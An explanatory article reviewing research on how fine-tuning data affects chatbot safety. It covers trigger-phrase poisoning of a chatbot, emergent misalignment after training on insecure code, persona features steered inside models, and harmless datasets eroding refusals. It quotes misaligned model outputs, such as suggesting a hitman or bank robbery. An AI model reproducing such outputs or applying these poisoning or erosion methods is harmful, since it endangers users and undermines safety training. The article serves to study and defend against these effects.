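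The researchers trained one set of chatbots on 28,000 harmless small-talk samples from PersonaChat and 12,000 offensive samples, so 30% of the data was toxic. They trained another set on 19,800 PersonaChat samples and 2,200 samples whose toxicity depends on context, so 10% was toxic. The context-dependent samples came from the same three DiaSafety classes as in the classifier comparison, which include ignoring a risk. For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on small talk alone.

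The table shows each chatbot's response toxicity rate for toxic contexts, averaged over three training runs with different samples of small talk.

| Chatbot | Offensive test: small talk only | Offensive test: 30% toxic data | Context-dependent test: small talk only | Context-dependent test: 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
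| Llama-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

All three chatbots became much more toxic. Llama-2-Chat's safety training did not prevent this, and the model had the highest toxicity rate after training on offensive data, possibly because it was the best at imitation. Its replies to harmless contexts were much closer to real replies than those of the other two, as measured by Fréchet BERT distance. But it had the lowest rate after training on context-dependent data, so skill at imitation can't fully explain the results. The models also differ in size and in how the researchers fine-tuned them, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

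Models can also pick up toxicity from much smaller shares of toxic data, which may get into a dataset by accident or because someone put them there.

### Why polite prompts miss the problem

Even after training on toxic data, the Llama-2 chatbot almost never gave toxic replies to harmless contexts, although it gave them to half of the toxic contexts. A developer who tested it with 1,000 friendly messages would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with it.

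In these datasets small talk always led to a harmless reply, so the chatbots learned when to be toxic as well as how. If Maya asks such a chatbot about its hobbies, it answers the question, but if she insults it or says something vile about her neighbours, it gives a toxic reply because the context resembles the toxic part of the training data.

Real users will supply such contexts. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 30% of user messages are abusive. If that estimate holds and the abusive messages resemble the test contexts, the Llama-2 chatbot would give toxic replies to roughly 2.5% to 15% of all messages. In a test with polite prompts, the rate was about zero.

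Still, developers shouldn't assume that their own chatbots will stay polite with polite users. The near-zero rate depends on how cleanly these datasets separate friendly contexts from toxic replies. In Maya and Tom's chat, "You're useless" follows an ordinary message about a bus, so a chatbot trained on many such chats could learn to insult people without provocation. The Reddit-trained model that Roller and colleagues tested also did badly in small talk.

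Another experiment by Cheruvu and colleagues shows how much the placement of toxic replies matters. They repeated attacks from earlier work in which a BART chatbot keeps learning from its conversations with users, some of whom are malicious programs. In one attack, the programs gave toxic replies whatever the previous message was. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 13.8% of harmless contexts and 54.8% of toxic ones. In the other attack, the programs were toxic only after certain trigger phrases. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 62.2% of contexts with a trigger, but only 1.2% of harmless contexts without one. Adding abusive prompts to a test would help reveal the effect of the first attack, but it would not reveal that of the second unless the developer happened to include a trigger.

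The classifier may also have lowered the measured rate of toxic replies to harmless contexts. It learned from the same kind of data as the chatbots, in which small talk never led to a toxic reply, so it might miss an insult that follows small talk.

### Why the two kinds of toxic data can't be compared

The experiment doesn't show that context-dependent toxicity is easier to learn, even though 10% toxic data produced higher rates in the context-dependent test than 30% did in the other test. The two tests used different toxic contexts, different amounts of training data and a separate classifier for each kind of toxicity. Some contexts may simply be more likely to draw a toxic reply. "I completely agree" counts as toxic when it answers a toxic statement, while an offensive reply is usually harder to produce.

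The classifier for context-dependent toxicity also gave results that don't fit its measured accuracy. It caught 59.7% of toxic replies in its test data, so at that rate it would flag only about 60% of a chatbot's replies even if all of them were toxic. It flagged 79.8% of BART's. Either it was better at detecting chatbots' toxic replies than the human-written ones in its test, perhaps because the chatbots repeated a few stock phrases, or it flagged many harmless replies because the message before them was toxic. The correction for missed replies that gave about 84% for the offensive Llama-2 chatbot can't be used for BART, because it would put BART's rate above 100%.

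Comparing each chatbot with its own small-talk version is safer, because both versions are given the same test and scored by the same classifier. Even if some flags are false alarms, a rise from 10.0% to 79.8% is hard to explain without a real change in the replies.

### A newer test with Reddit arguments

BART and BlenderBot date from around 2020 and Llama-2 from 2023. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a somewhat newer model, the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B. They used LoRA to train it on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. OpenAI's moderation service gave these replies an average harassment score of 0.36 out of 1.

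The researchers mainly wanted to stop the model from learning the toxicity. During training, they added an instruction to each post, such as a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response", and left it out when they tested the model. Four of the five instructions led to a lower harassment score than that of a model trained on unchanged posts and instructed to behave well only in the test. Stronger wording worked better, and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", did not work as well.

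A likely reason is that a rude reply is already fairly probable after a request for rudeness. The loss starts lower, so training has less to change, and the model can attribute the rudeness to the request. Without the request, the model has to learn rudeness as part of how it normally replies to a post. The experiment is closer to real chat data than most because people wrote the replies, but the researchers measured harassment only on the same kind of post, so it doesn't show whether the model also became ruder about other things.

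### When bad behaviour spreads beyond the training topic

Training a model on one kind of bad reply can affect its answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained only code with a security hole, with no warning to the user. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

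On a selected set of such questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning broadly malicious or harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A user who was fed up with her husband got the suggestion to hire a hitman, and a bored user got the suggestion to take expired medicine to feel woozy. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, the newer model at the time, and close to zero for weaker models.

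In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the insecure code was identical, the harm seems to come from what the answer implies about the assistant, namely that it quietly sabotaged someone who asked for help. This fits the result from Change My View, where a request for rudeness made the model less likely to be rude later.

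Emergent misalignment is also different from harmful compliance. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. A model that recommends a hitman to an unhappy wife could therefore have a low attack success rate, and a toxicity classifier might also miss the recommendation because it contains no abuse.

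Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when a test question looked like the training data. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate for all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected. Developers who fine-tune on dialogue should therefore test in the chat format used for training, including the system prompt. Stopping the training early seemed unlikely to help, because the model's coding skill and its misalignment did not develop in separate stages.

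### The "toxic persona" inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to find out why training on insecure code would lead to advice about hitmen. They first showed that training on incorrect advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect car advice, the model responded to a request for quick money with ideas such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

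To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most. The search had three steps:

1. Measure how active each of the 2.1 million features is on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
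2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Steer the model with each feature and see whether its answers become more or less malicious.

Steering means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down.

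One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, had a particularly strong effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it responds to prompts that ask the model to play a character without limits. Several of the other nine features the researchers singled out relate to sarcasm.

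Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so when a model is trained on bad advice, making that character more active lowers the training loss. But the character also has other habits, which appear when a user asks about something else. By the same logic, a chatbot trained on Tom's messages might learn not only his favourite insult but also to write as someone who doesn't care what happens to Maya, and it might then fail her when she needs help.

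The feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the usual test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature's activity as an early warning, but only with access to the model's activations and a suitable autoencoder.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and playing a character became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and responding to a crisis became less active. The second change is worrying for chatbots that may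 have to recognise a user in danger. Steering a single feature in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning did.

### Does this happen with real conversations?

On the evidence so far, models pick up toxicity much less reliably from human conversations than from model-written examples. In the studies by Betley, Wang and Vetter and their colleagues, the data with a clear effect came from language models, and most examples were a single request and answer. Messages from a forum or a support desk are written by people and usually belong to longer exchanges.

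Wang and colleagues also trained models on text written by people, mostly code and mathematics. The effect on misalignment was small and inconsistent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The models that gave misaligned answers also tended to be incoherent. One of them, trained on harmless Python functions, advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance". Misalignment and incoherence both decreased when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the training answers, so unfamiliar human phrasing may have affected the models more than any bad content did. Betley and colleagues count these results as broad misalignment, while Wang and colleagues doubt that they are the same effect. Wang and colleagues' reading seems better, since good data also caused some of these problems.

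Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found text about villains and domination, as well as bitter political blog posts. They paired each document with a matching user request and trained models on the pairs. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in that case almost a third of the answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the documents. Models trained on these gave up to 10.8% misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. Similar pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect, which shows that the dark content mattered, but training on the original human-written text was not enough to pass it on.

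Blog posts and fan pages are poor stand-ins for chat, though, because a long article would be an odd reply to any message, unlike "You're useless." Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the experiment whether the documents failed because people wrote them or because they didn't read like answers.

The chatbots that Cheruvu and colleagues trained are closer to the case in question. Their small talk stayed polite even when 30% of their training replies were offensive, which is some evidence against a broad change of character. The evidence is limited because the models were old and small, and the classifier detected only toxic replies, not friendly advice that could hurt someone.

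The risk is probably greater when a model writes the training conversations, as GPT-J did for Zheng and colleagues' emotional-support dialogues. Such dialogues have the same format and machine-written style as the data that caused emergent misalignment. If some of them contain careless advice, testing the chatbot only on the training topic could miss the damage. A better test would also include unrelated open questions, such as what to do about a dull evening or an annoying husband, and use a judge model to check the answers for harmful suggestions as well as rude words.

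## Can harmless dialogue data, such as summaries, weaken a model's safety?

Training a model on friendly chats and their summaries can make it much more likely to carry out harmful requests. The size of the effect depends on the model and the training settings, and sometimes there is no effect. The evidence on toxic text comes from non-dialogue data.

### Toxic text after training on Dolly

In 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found that LoRA training on ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset made five of six small models more toxic. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs before and after this training, for all test prompts and for the severely toxic ones.

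| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Severe prompts: before | Severe prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

The models' rates of toxic text ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after. Llama-2-7B may have been the exception because it already wrote about as much toxic text before training as the other models did afterward.

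These results are only indirect evidence about dialogue. Dolly includes some summarisation, but each example is a single instruction and answer. The outputs were also 50-token continuations, mostly of unfinished sentences. A chatbot might comment on half a sentence where a less polished model would finish it, so part of the rise could come from models finishing sentences again.

The same study suggests that a model can lose its refusals without becoming abusive. Hawkins and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-2B that a member of the public had modified to refuse less often. Its toxicity rate was 0.8%, close to the original's 0.6% and far below the 6.0% of the version trained on Dolly. However, an uncensored Llama-2 reached 10%. The experiments on SAMSum, a set of invented messenger chats with summaries, measured harmful compliance rather than toxic text, so their results don't necessarily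 mean that the models became more toxic.

### What happened after training on SAMSum

Four groups have trained safety-tuned models on SAMSum with no harmful examples added. Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning, while Hsu and colleagues used LoRA on 1,000 of the chats. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, compared full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same model, and Springer and colleagues compared them on two newer models. All four groups sent the trained models harmful requests and had a judge model rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues report the share of replies rated 5 as the attack success rate, and the others report the mean harmfulness score.

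| Study | Model | Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full | Attack success rate | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B | Full | Attack success rate | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.10 | 1.16 |
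| Hsu and colleagues | Gemma | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full | Harmfulness score | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Full | Harmfulness score | 1.24 | 2.15 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.24 | 2.07 |
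| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Full | Harmfulness score | 1.11 | 1.77 |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA | Harmfulness score | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Llama-2 became less safe in all three studies that used it, and Qwen3 became less safe with both methods. Gemma stayed safe in both studies that used it, even though it learned the task. Its ROUGE score rose to about 50, close to Llama-2's.

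Springer and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning raised harmfulness, but Llama-3.2-3B's score fell slightly after LoRA training on SAMSum. SAMSum was also the least damaging of the three harmless datasets they tried on Qwen3, whose score rose to 3.63 after LoRA training on just 100 school arithmetic problems. These results give no sign that dialogue is an especially dangerous kind of harmless data.

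A small change in the mean can hide a larger change in the number of the worst replies. In Luo and colleagues' test, full fine-tuning raised the mean by only 0.26 points, but replies rated 5 increased from 4 to 18 out of 330.

None of these experiments measured whether the models became ruder, either in chat or in their summaries. They also tested the models with direct questions, which a service that accepts only chat logs and returns only summaries would rarely receive. The results therefore matter more for a general assistant trained to summarise as one of its tasks.

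### Why the SAMSum results differ

Qi et al. and Luo et al. got very different results from nearly the same experiment. Both groups fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum with the same learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights), then measured the share of replies to 330 harmful requests that were rated 5. That share was 23.4% in one study and 5.5% in the other.

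The most likely reason is warm-up, a common practice in which training begins with very small updates to the model and gradually increases them to full size. Luo and colleagues used warm-up, but Qi and colleagues at first did not. When Qi and colleagues added a ten-step warm-up, the attack success rate after training on SAMSum fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model summarised just as well. Luo and colleagues also trained for one epoch instead of three, but this probably mattered less, because the attack success rate for Qi and colleagues' model had already reached 22.1% after its first ten steps. The two groups also used different judge models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which could account for some of the gap.

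LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in three of the four direct comparisons in the table. One of the four is weak because it compares Llama-2 results from two different groups, but each of the others compares the methods within a single study. With Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA did no measurable damage, while full fine-tuning raised the score to 1.77. With Qwen3, the two methods were almost equally harmful. Springer and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods on each model, although LoRA often works best with a higher one, so their LoRA runs may simply have changed the models less. Luo and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both methods, but in their study LoRA models learned to summarise nearly as well as fully fine-tuned ones.

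It is harder to say whether Gemma keeps its safety better than Llama during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a learning rate a quarter of Llama-2's, so its good result may be due to smaller weight updates. Hsu and colleagues got a similar result with LoRA, which makes a real advantage for Gemma more plausible, although their Gemma lost its safety when they mixed 100 harmful examples into the same chats. Their two Llama models are also hard to compare because, with the settings they describe, Llama-2 would have taken about 1,000 training steps on SAMSum and Llama-3 fewer than 100.

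Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. In Hsu and colleagues' count of replies without a refusal phrase, Llama-3 went from 6.4% to 7.3%, about three more requests out of 330. Their list of refusal phrases also included "Hello!", so a model that greeted the user and then complied would have counted as refusing. A model that learns from SAMSum to skip greetings could appear less safe on that measure even if it complied with no more requests than before. The judge's ratings in the table avoid this problem.

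### Real messages from customer support

SAMSum is a mild test of whether harmless dialogue data weakens safety, because linguists invented the chats and the model learns only to summarise them. A support chatbot, by contrast, learns to answer customers from real messages.

Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, trained open chat models with up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, the broad set of harmful requests. The average rate of strong refusals across models fell from 42.6% before training to single digits afterwards, and harmful compliance rose.

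The fall in refusals probably overstates the rise in compliance. The trained models often steered philosophical questions back towards bookings. If a model did the same with a question about explosives, it would neither refuse nor comply.

The worst results came from training data that still contained personal details. Models trained on those data gave harmful replies that also leaked personal details at double-digit rates, and some leaked identifying information when answering philosophical questions. Choudhari and Singh also tried swapping the speakers' roles in the training data, which reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals. They conclude that developers should remove personal data for safety reasons as well as legal ones.

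It is unclear why personal details would weaken refusals. One possibility is that a safety-trained model tends to avoid giving out names and booking details, whereas support staff give them out routinely. Training the model to imitate the staff would weaken this tendency, and may also make the model less likely to refuse other requests. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Choudhari and Singh's result looks far worse than those for SAMSum, but the studies used different models and test sets. Choudhari and Singh's models also started out firmly refusing fewer than half of the requests. A fair comparison would require training the same model separately on support messages and on SAMSum, with the same number of examples and the same settings.

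Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's privacy protections while it continues to refuse harmful requests. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model trained on emotional support conversations began violating personal boundaries in unrelated situations, although models with this problem still scored well on standard tests of safety and ability. In controlled experiments, the problem appeared when training encouraged models to be proactively helpful. For example, a support chatbot might share one customer's circumstances with someone else, unprompted, because the information seemed useful. A toxicity classifier or a set of harmful requests probably wouldn't detect this.

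### Training and testing in other languages

Many developers fine-tune a model to improve it in their own language, and an English safety test may not show how this affects the model's safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had Gemini write 1,000 harmless instructions and answers in the style of Dolly and translate them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to train six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each language version, with three random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. Native speakers checked the translated requests. Like the original Dolly, these data are not dialogue, and the tests measured compliance rather than toxic text.

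The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with harmful requests before and after training in Portuguese or Hindi.

| Model | Training language | English requests: before | English requests: after | Training-language requests: before | Training-language requests: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
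| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma was among the models that stayed safer after training on SAMSum, but its smallest current version became much less safe here, complying with 65.5% of harmful requests after training in English alone. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but it also became less likely to follow ordinary ones, which suggests general damage rather than better judgement.

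After training in Portuguese, the larger Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Testing only in English would have missed this change, one of the largest, because the model's compliance with English requests generally fell after training in another language.

These experiments also show how much the training settings matter. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues multiplied LoRA's correction to the weights by eight, and English training raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 30.2% to 65.5%. When they multiplied the correction by two instead, compliance still rose, but only to 44.1%. This 21.4-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models in the SAMSum table.

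Poor translation could have affected a few results. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for the other languages. Changes in safety were not consistently linked to changes in general ability, so a developer can't assume that a model that still scores well on knowledge questions also still refuses harmful requests.

### Safety in the first few tokens

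Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless data would weaken refusals. One is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues tested this by choosing the first words of the model's replies. The pretrained version of Llama-2, which normally gave harmful answers to most of their requests, did so for only 2.1% when they made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they made the safety-trained version start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

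This could make a model vulnerable to training on summaries. Llama-2-Chat tends to begin its answers to ordinary requests with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" A SAMSum summary begins with its content, often a name. Suppose the model gives "Maya" a probability of 0.0001 as the first word of its reply. That token adds −log 0.0001, or about 9.2, to the loss, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. Early in training, the first few tokens therefore have a disproportionate effect on how the weights change.

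Qi and colleagues suspect that the model overgeneralises from this. As it learns not to open with "Sure", it may also become less likely to open with "I cannot", and without that opening little else prevents a harmful answer.

The timing fits this explanation well. On SAMSum, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps, or 640 chats, and was only slightly higher after more than 600 steps, at 25.5% in that run. Qi and colleagues also measured the gradients, which determine how the weights change at each step, and found that those from the first few tokens were much larger than the rest at the start of training. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradients before each step, so large gradients don't necessarily produce large steps, but they can still dominate the direction of those steps.

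To test the explanation further, Qi and colleagues designed a form of training that holds back changes to the first five tokens. It multiplies each token's gradient by a weight:

w = 2 / [1 + (p_new / p_old)^β]

Here p_old is the original model's probability for the target token, p_new is its current probability, and β controls how strict the limit is. For the second to fifth tokens β is 2, so once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight drops to about 0.02 and training almost stops raising its probability. After the fifth token β is 0.1, and the same increase would leave the weight at about 0.89.

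The table compares the results of training Llama-2 on SAMSum with and without this limit. These extra comparisons did not include Gemma.

| Training on SAMSum | Attack success rate | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8% | 51.9 |
| First tokens limited | 23.1% | 50.2 |
| First tokens limited, with warm-up | 3.2% | 50.1 |
| Ordinary, after extra safety training | 2.1% | 52.4 |

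On SAMSum, limiting the first tokens did almost nothing on its own, and nearly all the benefit came from warm-up. Qi and colleagues credit the limit with most of their method's benefit, which holds for some of the harmful datasets they tried but not for SAMSum.

The explanation could still be right even though the limit failed on SAMSum. At the start of training, p_new equals p_old, so every weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in ordinary training. The limit takes effect only after the probabilities have moved, which may be too late if the damage happens within a few steps. But on a dataset of database queries, the limit alone cut the attack success rate from 15.4% to 2.0%, so it evidently can act in time. It is not clear why it didn't on SAMSum.

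The last row of the table is better evidence for the explanation. Before training Llama-2 on SAMSum, Qi and colleagues taught it to return to a refusal even after a reply had begun harmfully. This should help if safety depends too much on the opening words, and the attack success rate after SAMSum was only 2.1%. However, half of the extra safety training consisted of ordinary refusals from the first word, so some of the benefit may have come from more practice at refusing in general.

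Gemma is a problem for this account. Gemma-1.1-7B opened 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable", so its refusals were as uniform as Llama-2's and should have been as easy to disrupt. Yet fine-tuning on SAMSum barely affected it. Its lower learning rate could be the reason, and training Gemma at Llama-2's rate would help test this.

### Curvature that bends training towards sensitive weights

Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that a model's safety is sensitive to changes in only a few of the many directions in which training could move its billions of weights. Their theory is that training on a harmless task may start in a safe direction and then curve into one of these dangerous ones, even though such a task would seem unlikely to push the weights that way.

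They first approximate the damage to safety from a change in the weights, Δθ:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F describes how strongly the model's safe behaviour changes when its weights move in each direction. If only a few directions have large values in F, most changes to the weights do little harm to safety. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated.

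They then ask where training takes the weights after a short time t:

Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The gradient g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the start, so training moves the weights the opposite way. H describes the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the weights move. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm, but the second can still move the weights along them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with t², and the damage, which depends on the square of that distance, grows with t⁴. While t is small, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

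The theory therefore predicts that safety will decline slowly at first and then rapidly. Most of Llama-2's decline on SAMSum instead came in the first ten steps, with little afterwards. The theory could still be right, because it applies only near the start of training and describes changes in probabilities, while the attack success rate counts fully harmful replies. Ten full-sized steps might already take the model past the period the theory covers.

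Warm-up is a more serious problem for this theory, in which time corresponds roughly to the total size of the steps taken. Qi and colleagues' ten-step warm-up reduced that total by only about 1%, so it should have had little effect on the final model, yet it prevented most of the damage. The theory treats training as a smooth path, but the harm to Llama-2 may have come from a few early steps too large for that description to hold.

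Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory in their own experiments. For each trained model, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, datasets of bad medical and financial advice had scores similar to those of openly harmful data, while harmless datasets, including SAMSum, scored much lower. These scores broadly matched the harmfulness ratings. With LoRA, the scores had no clear relationship to the ratings, although LoRA training on SAMSum did make Qwen3 less safe.

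The overlap score also shows only where the weights ended up, not whether curvature moved them there. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature term because calculating it for models of this size takes too much compute. They present the score as a way to predict risk before deployment, but a developer can calculate it only after training the model.

Some other SAMSum results support the idea that direction matters. Luo and colleagues designed a version of LoRA that starts in directions important for summaries and unimportant for refusals. With its strictest setting, Llama-2's harmfulness score was unchanged by training, at 1.097, and its ROUGE score was slightly higher than with full fine-tuning. But this method chooses its starting directions once and never updates them. Springer and colleagues argue that such protection is only temporary because training will curve back towards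 the sensitive directions. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the protection lasted through one epoch of SAMSum, which was long enough for the model to learn the task.

The multilingual experiments also suggest that the size of the change inside a model is a poor predictor of the harm. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues compared how the models internally represented harmful and harmless requests before and after training. In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest shifts, but the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original level of compliance with harmful requests. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts accompanied the largest increases in compliance.

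### A gap between old habits and new targets

Harmless data may also weaken safety by correcting a model's excessive caution. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, point out that a cautious model sometimes refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training on good answers to such requests teaches the model to answer them. This is an improvement, but the model may learn to refuse less in general, even when requests really are harmful.

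In one test, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of 100 harmless examples. The answers were the same in every set, but the original model refused the requests in some sets more often than in others.

| Requests the original model refused | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original model scored 1.01, so the damage grew steadily with the gap between the old behaviour and the new. The researchers used only one random seed, but the difference between the first and last rows is large. They also found that a gap alone is not enough to cause damage, because when the harmless requests shared an obvious superficial feature, the model could learn to ignore that feature and keep refusing harmful requests.

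Ordinary instruction data barely weakened the safety of the three models tested. After training on Alpaca, their average ratings on AdvBench's harmful requests were between 1.00 and 1.13. This fits the theory, because safety-trained models seldom refuse instructions like those in Alpaca.

By the same reasoning, SAMSum should do little harm. A model has no obvious reason to refuse to summarise a chat about a wedding planner, so training on such summaries should not make it refuse less. That matches the results for Gemma and Llama-3, but not those for Qwen3 or for Llama-2 without warm-up. Wang, Hu and colleagues used SAMSum only to dilute their own data, so they did not test the effect of SAMSum alone. A simple check would be to count how often Llama-2 and Qwen3 refuse to summarise SAMSum chats before any fine-tuning.

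The explanation may still work if the gap includes style as well as refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues define the gap broadly, as the difference between what the model would have done and what the training answer does, but they measured only refusals. Llama-2's tendency to open with "Sure" would be a gap in style. The experiment by Fraser and colleagues on Dolly and Alpaca is consistent with this, since training Llama on its own answers weakened its safety much less than training it on the original answers.

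ROUGE roughly measures how close each model's summaries were to the training targets, but it didn't predict how much safety the models lost in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 34, Gemma 32 and Llama-3 29. Llama-2 therefore started closest to the targets and Llama-3 furthest from them, but Llama-2 lost the most safety. ROUGE mostly compares wording, though, and might not reflect a difference in opening phrases that matters a great deal in training.

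This explanation also doesn't easily account for the benefit of warm-up, because the gap depends on the original model and the data, and neither changes when a developer starts training more gently. The gap might determine what the model has to unlearn, while the size of the first training steps determines how much else it loses. For Llama-2 on SAMSum, the explanation based on the first few tokens fits the evidence best, because it accounts for both the early damage and the benefit of a gentle start. Nobody has shown that it explains Qwen3's larger rise or the loss of refusals after training on support messages.

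## Does removing toxic conversations before training work?

Removing toxic conversations from the training data makes a chatbot less toxic, but usually not as safe as one trained on clean data. In the most direct test, which used a Llama-2 chatbot, the best filter undid about half of the increase in offensive replies caused by toxic training data, and a third of the increase in replies that are harmful only in context. Filters also remove harmless text, including some of the best examples of how to answer an abusive user.

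### The procedure

A developer who wants to filter a set of chats can work through six steps:

1. Choose the unit to remove, which can be a single turn, a context and its reply, or a whole conversation.
2. Score each unit with a classifier or judge model that can see the preceding turns.
3. Set a threshold and remove everything that scores above it.
4. Read a random sample of the removed items and another of the kept ones.
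5. Train the chatbot on what remains.
6. Test it on friendly and abusive contexts, next to a chatbot trained on the unfiltered data.

When scoring a conversation, the classifier should judge whether the reply is toxic given the context, not whether the two together are toxic. A comment scorer given both can flag a good answer just because the user's message was abusive. Cheruvu and colleagues' method may have the same weakness, because they asked Llama-2-Chat about the whole conversation.

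### What to remove

The smallest cut to Maya and Tom's exchange about the film would remove only the turn "You're useless." This would leave two messages from Maya in a row, which does little harm here. But if she had answered "Don't talk to me like that", the cut would leave her objecting to a message that is no longer in the data.

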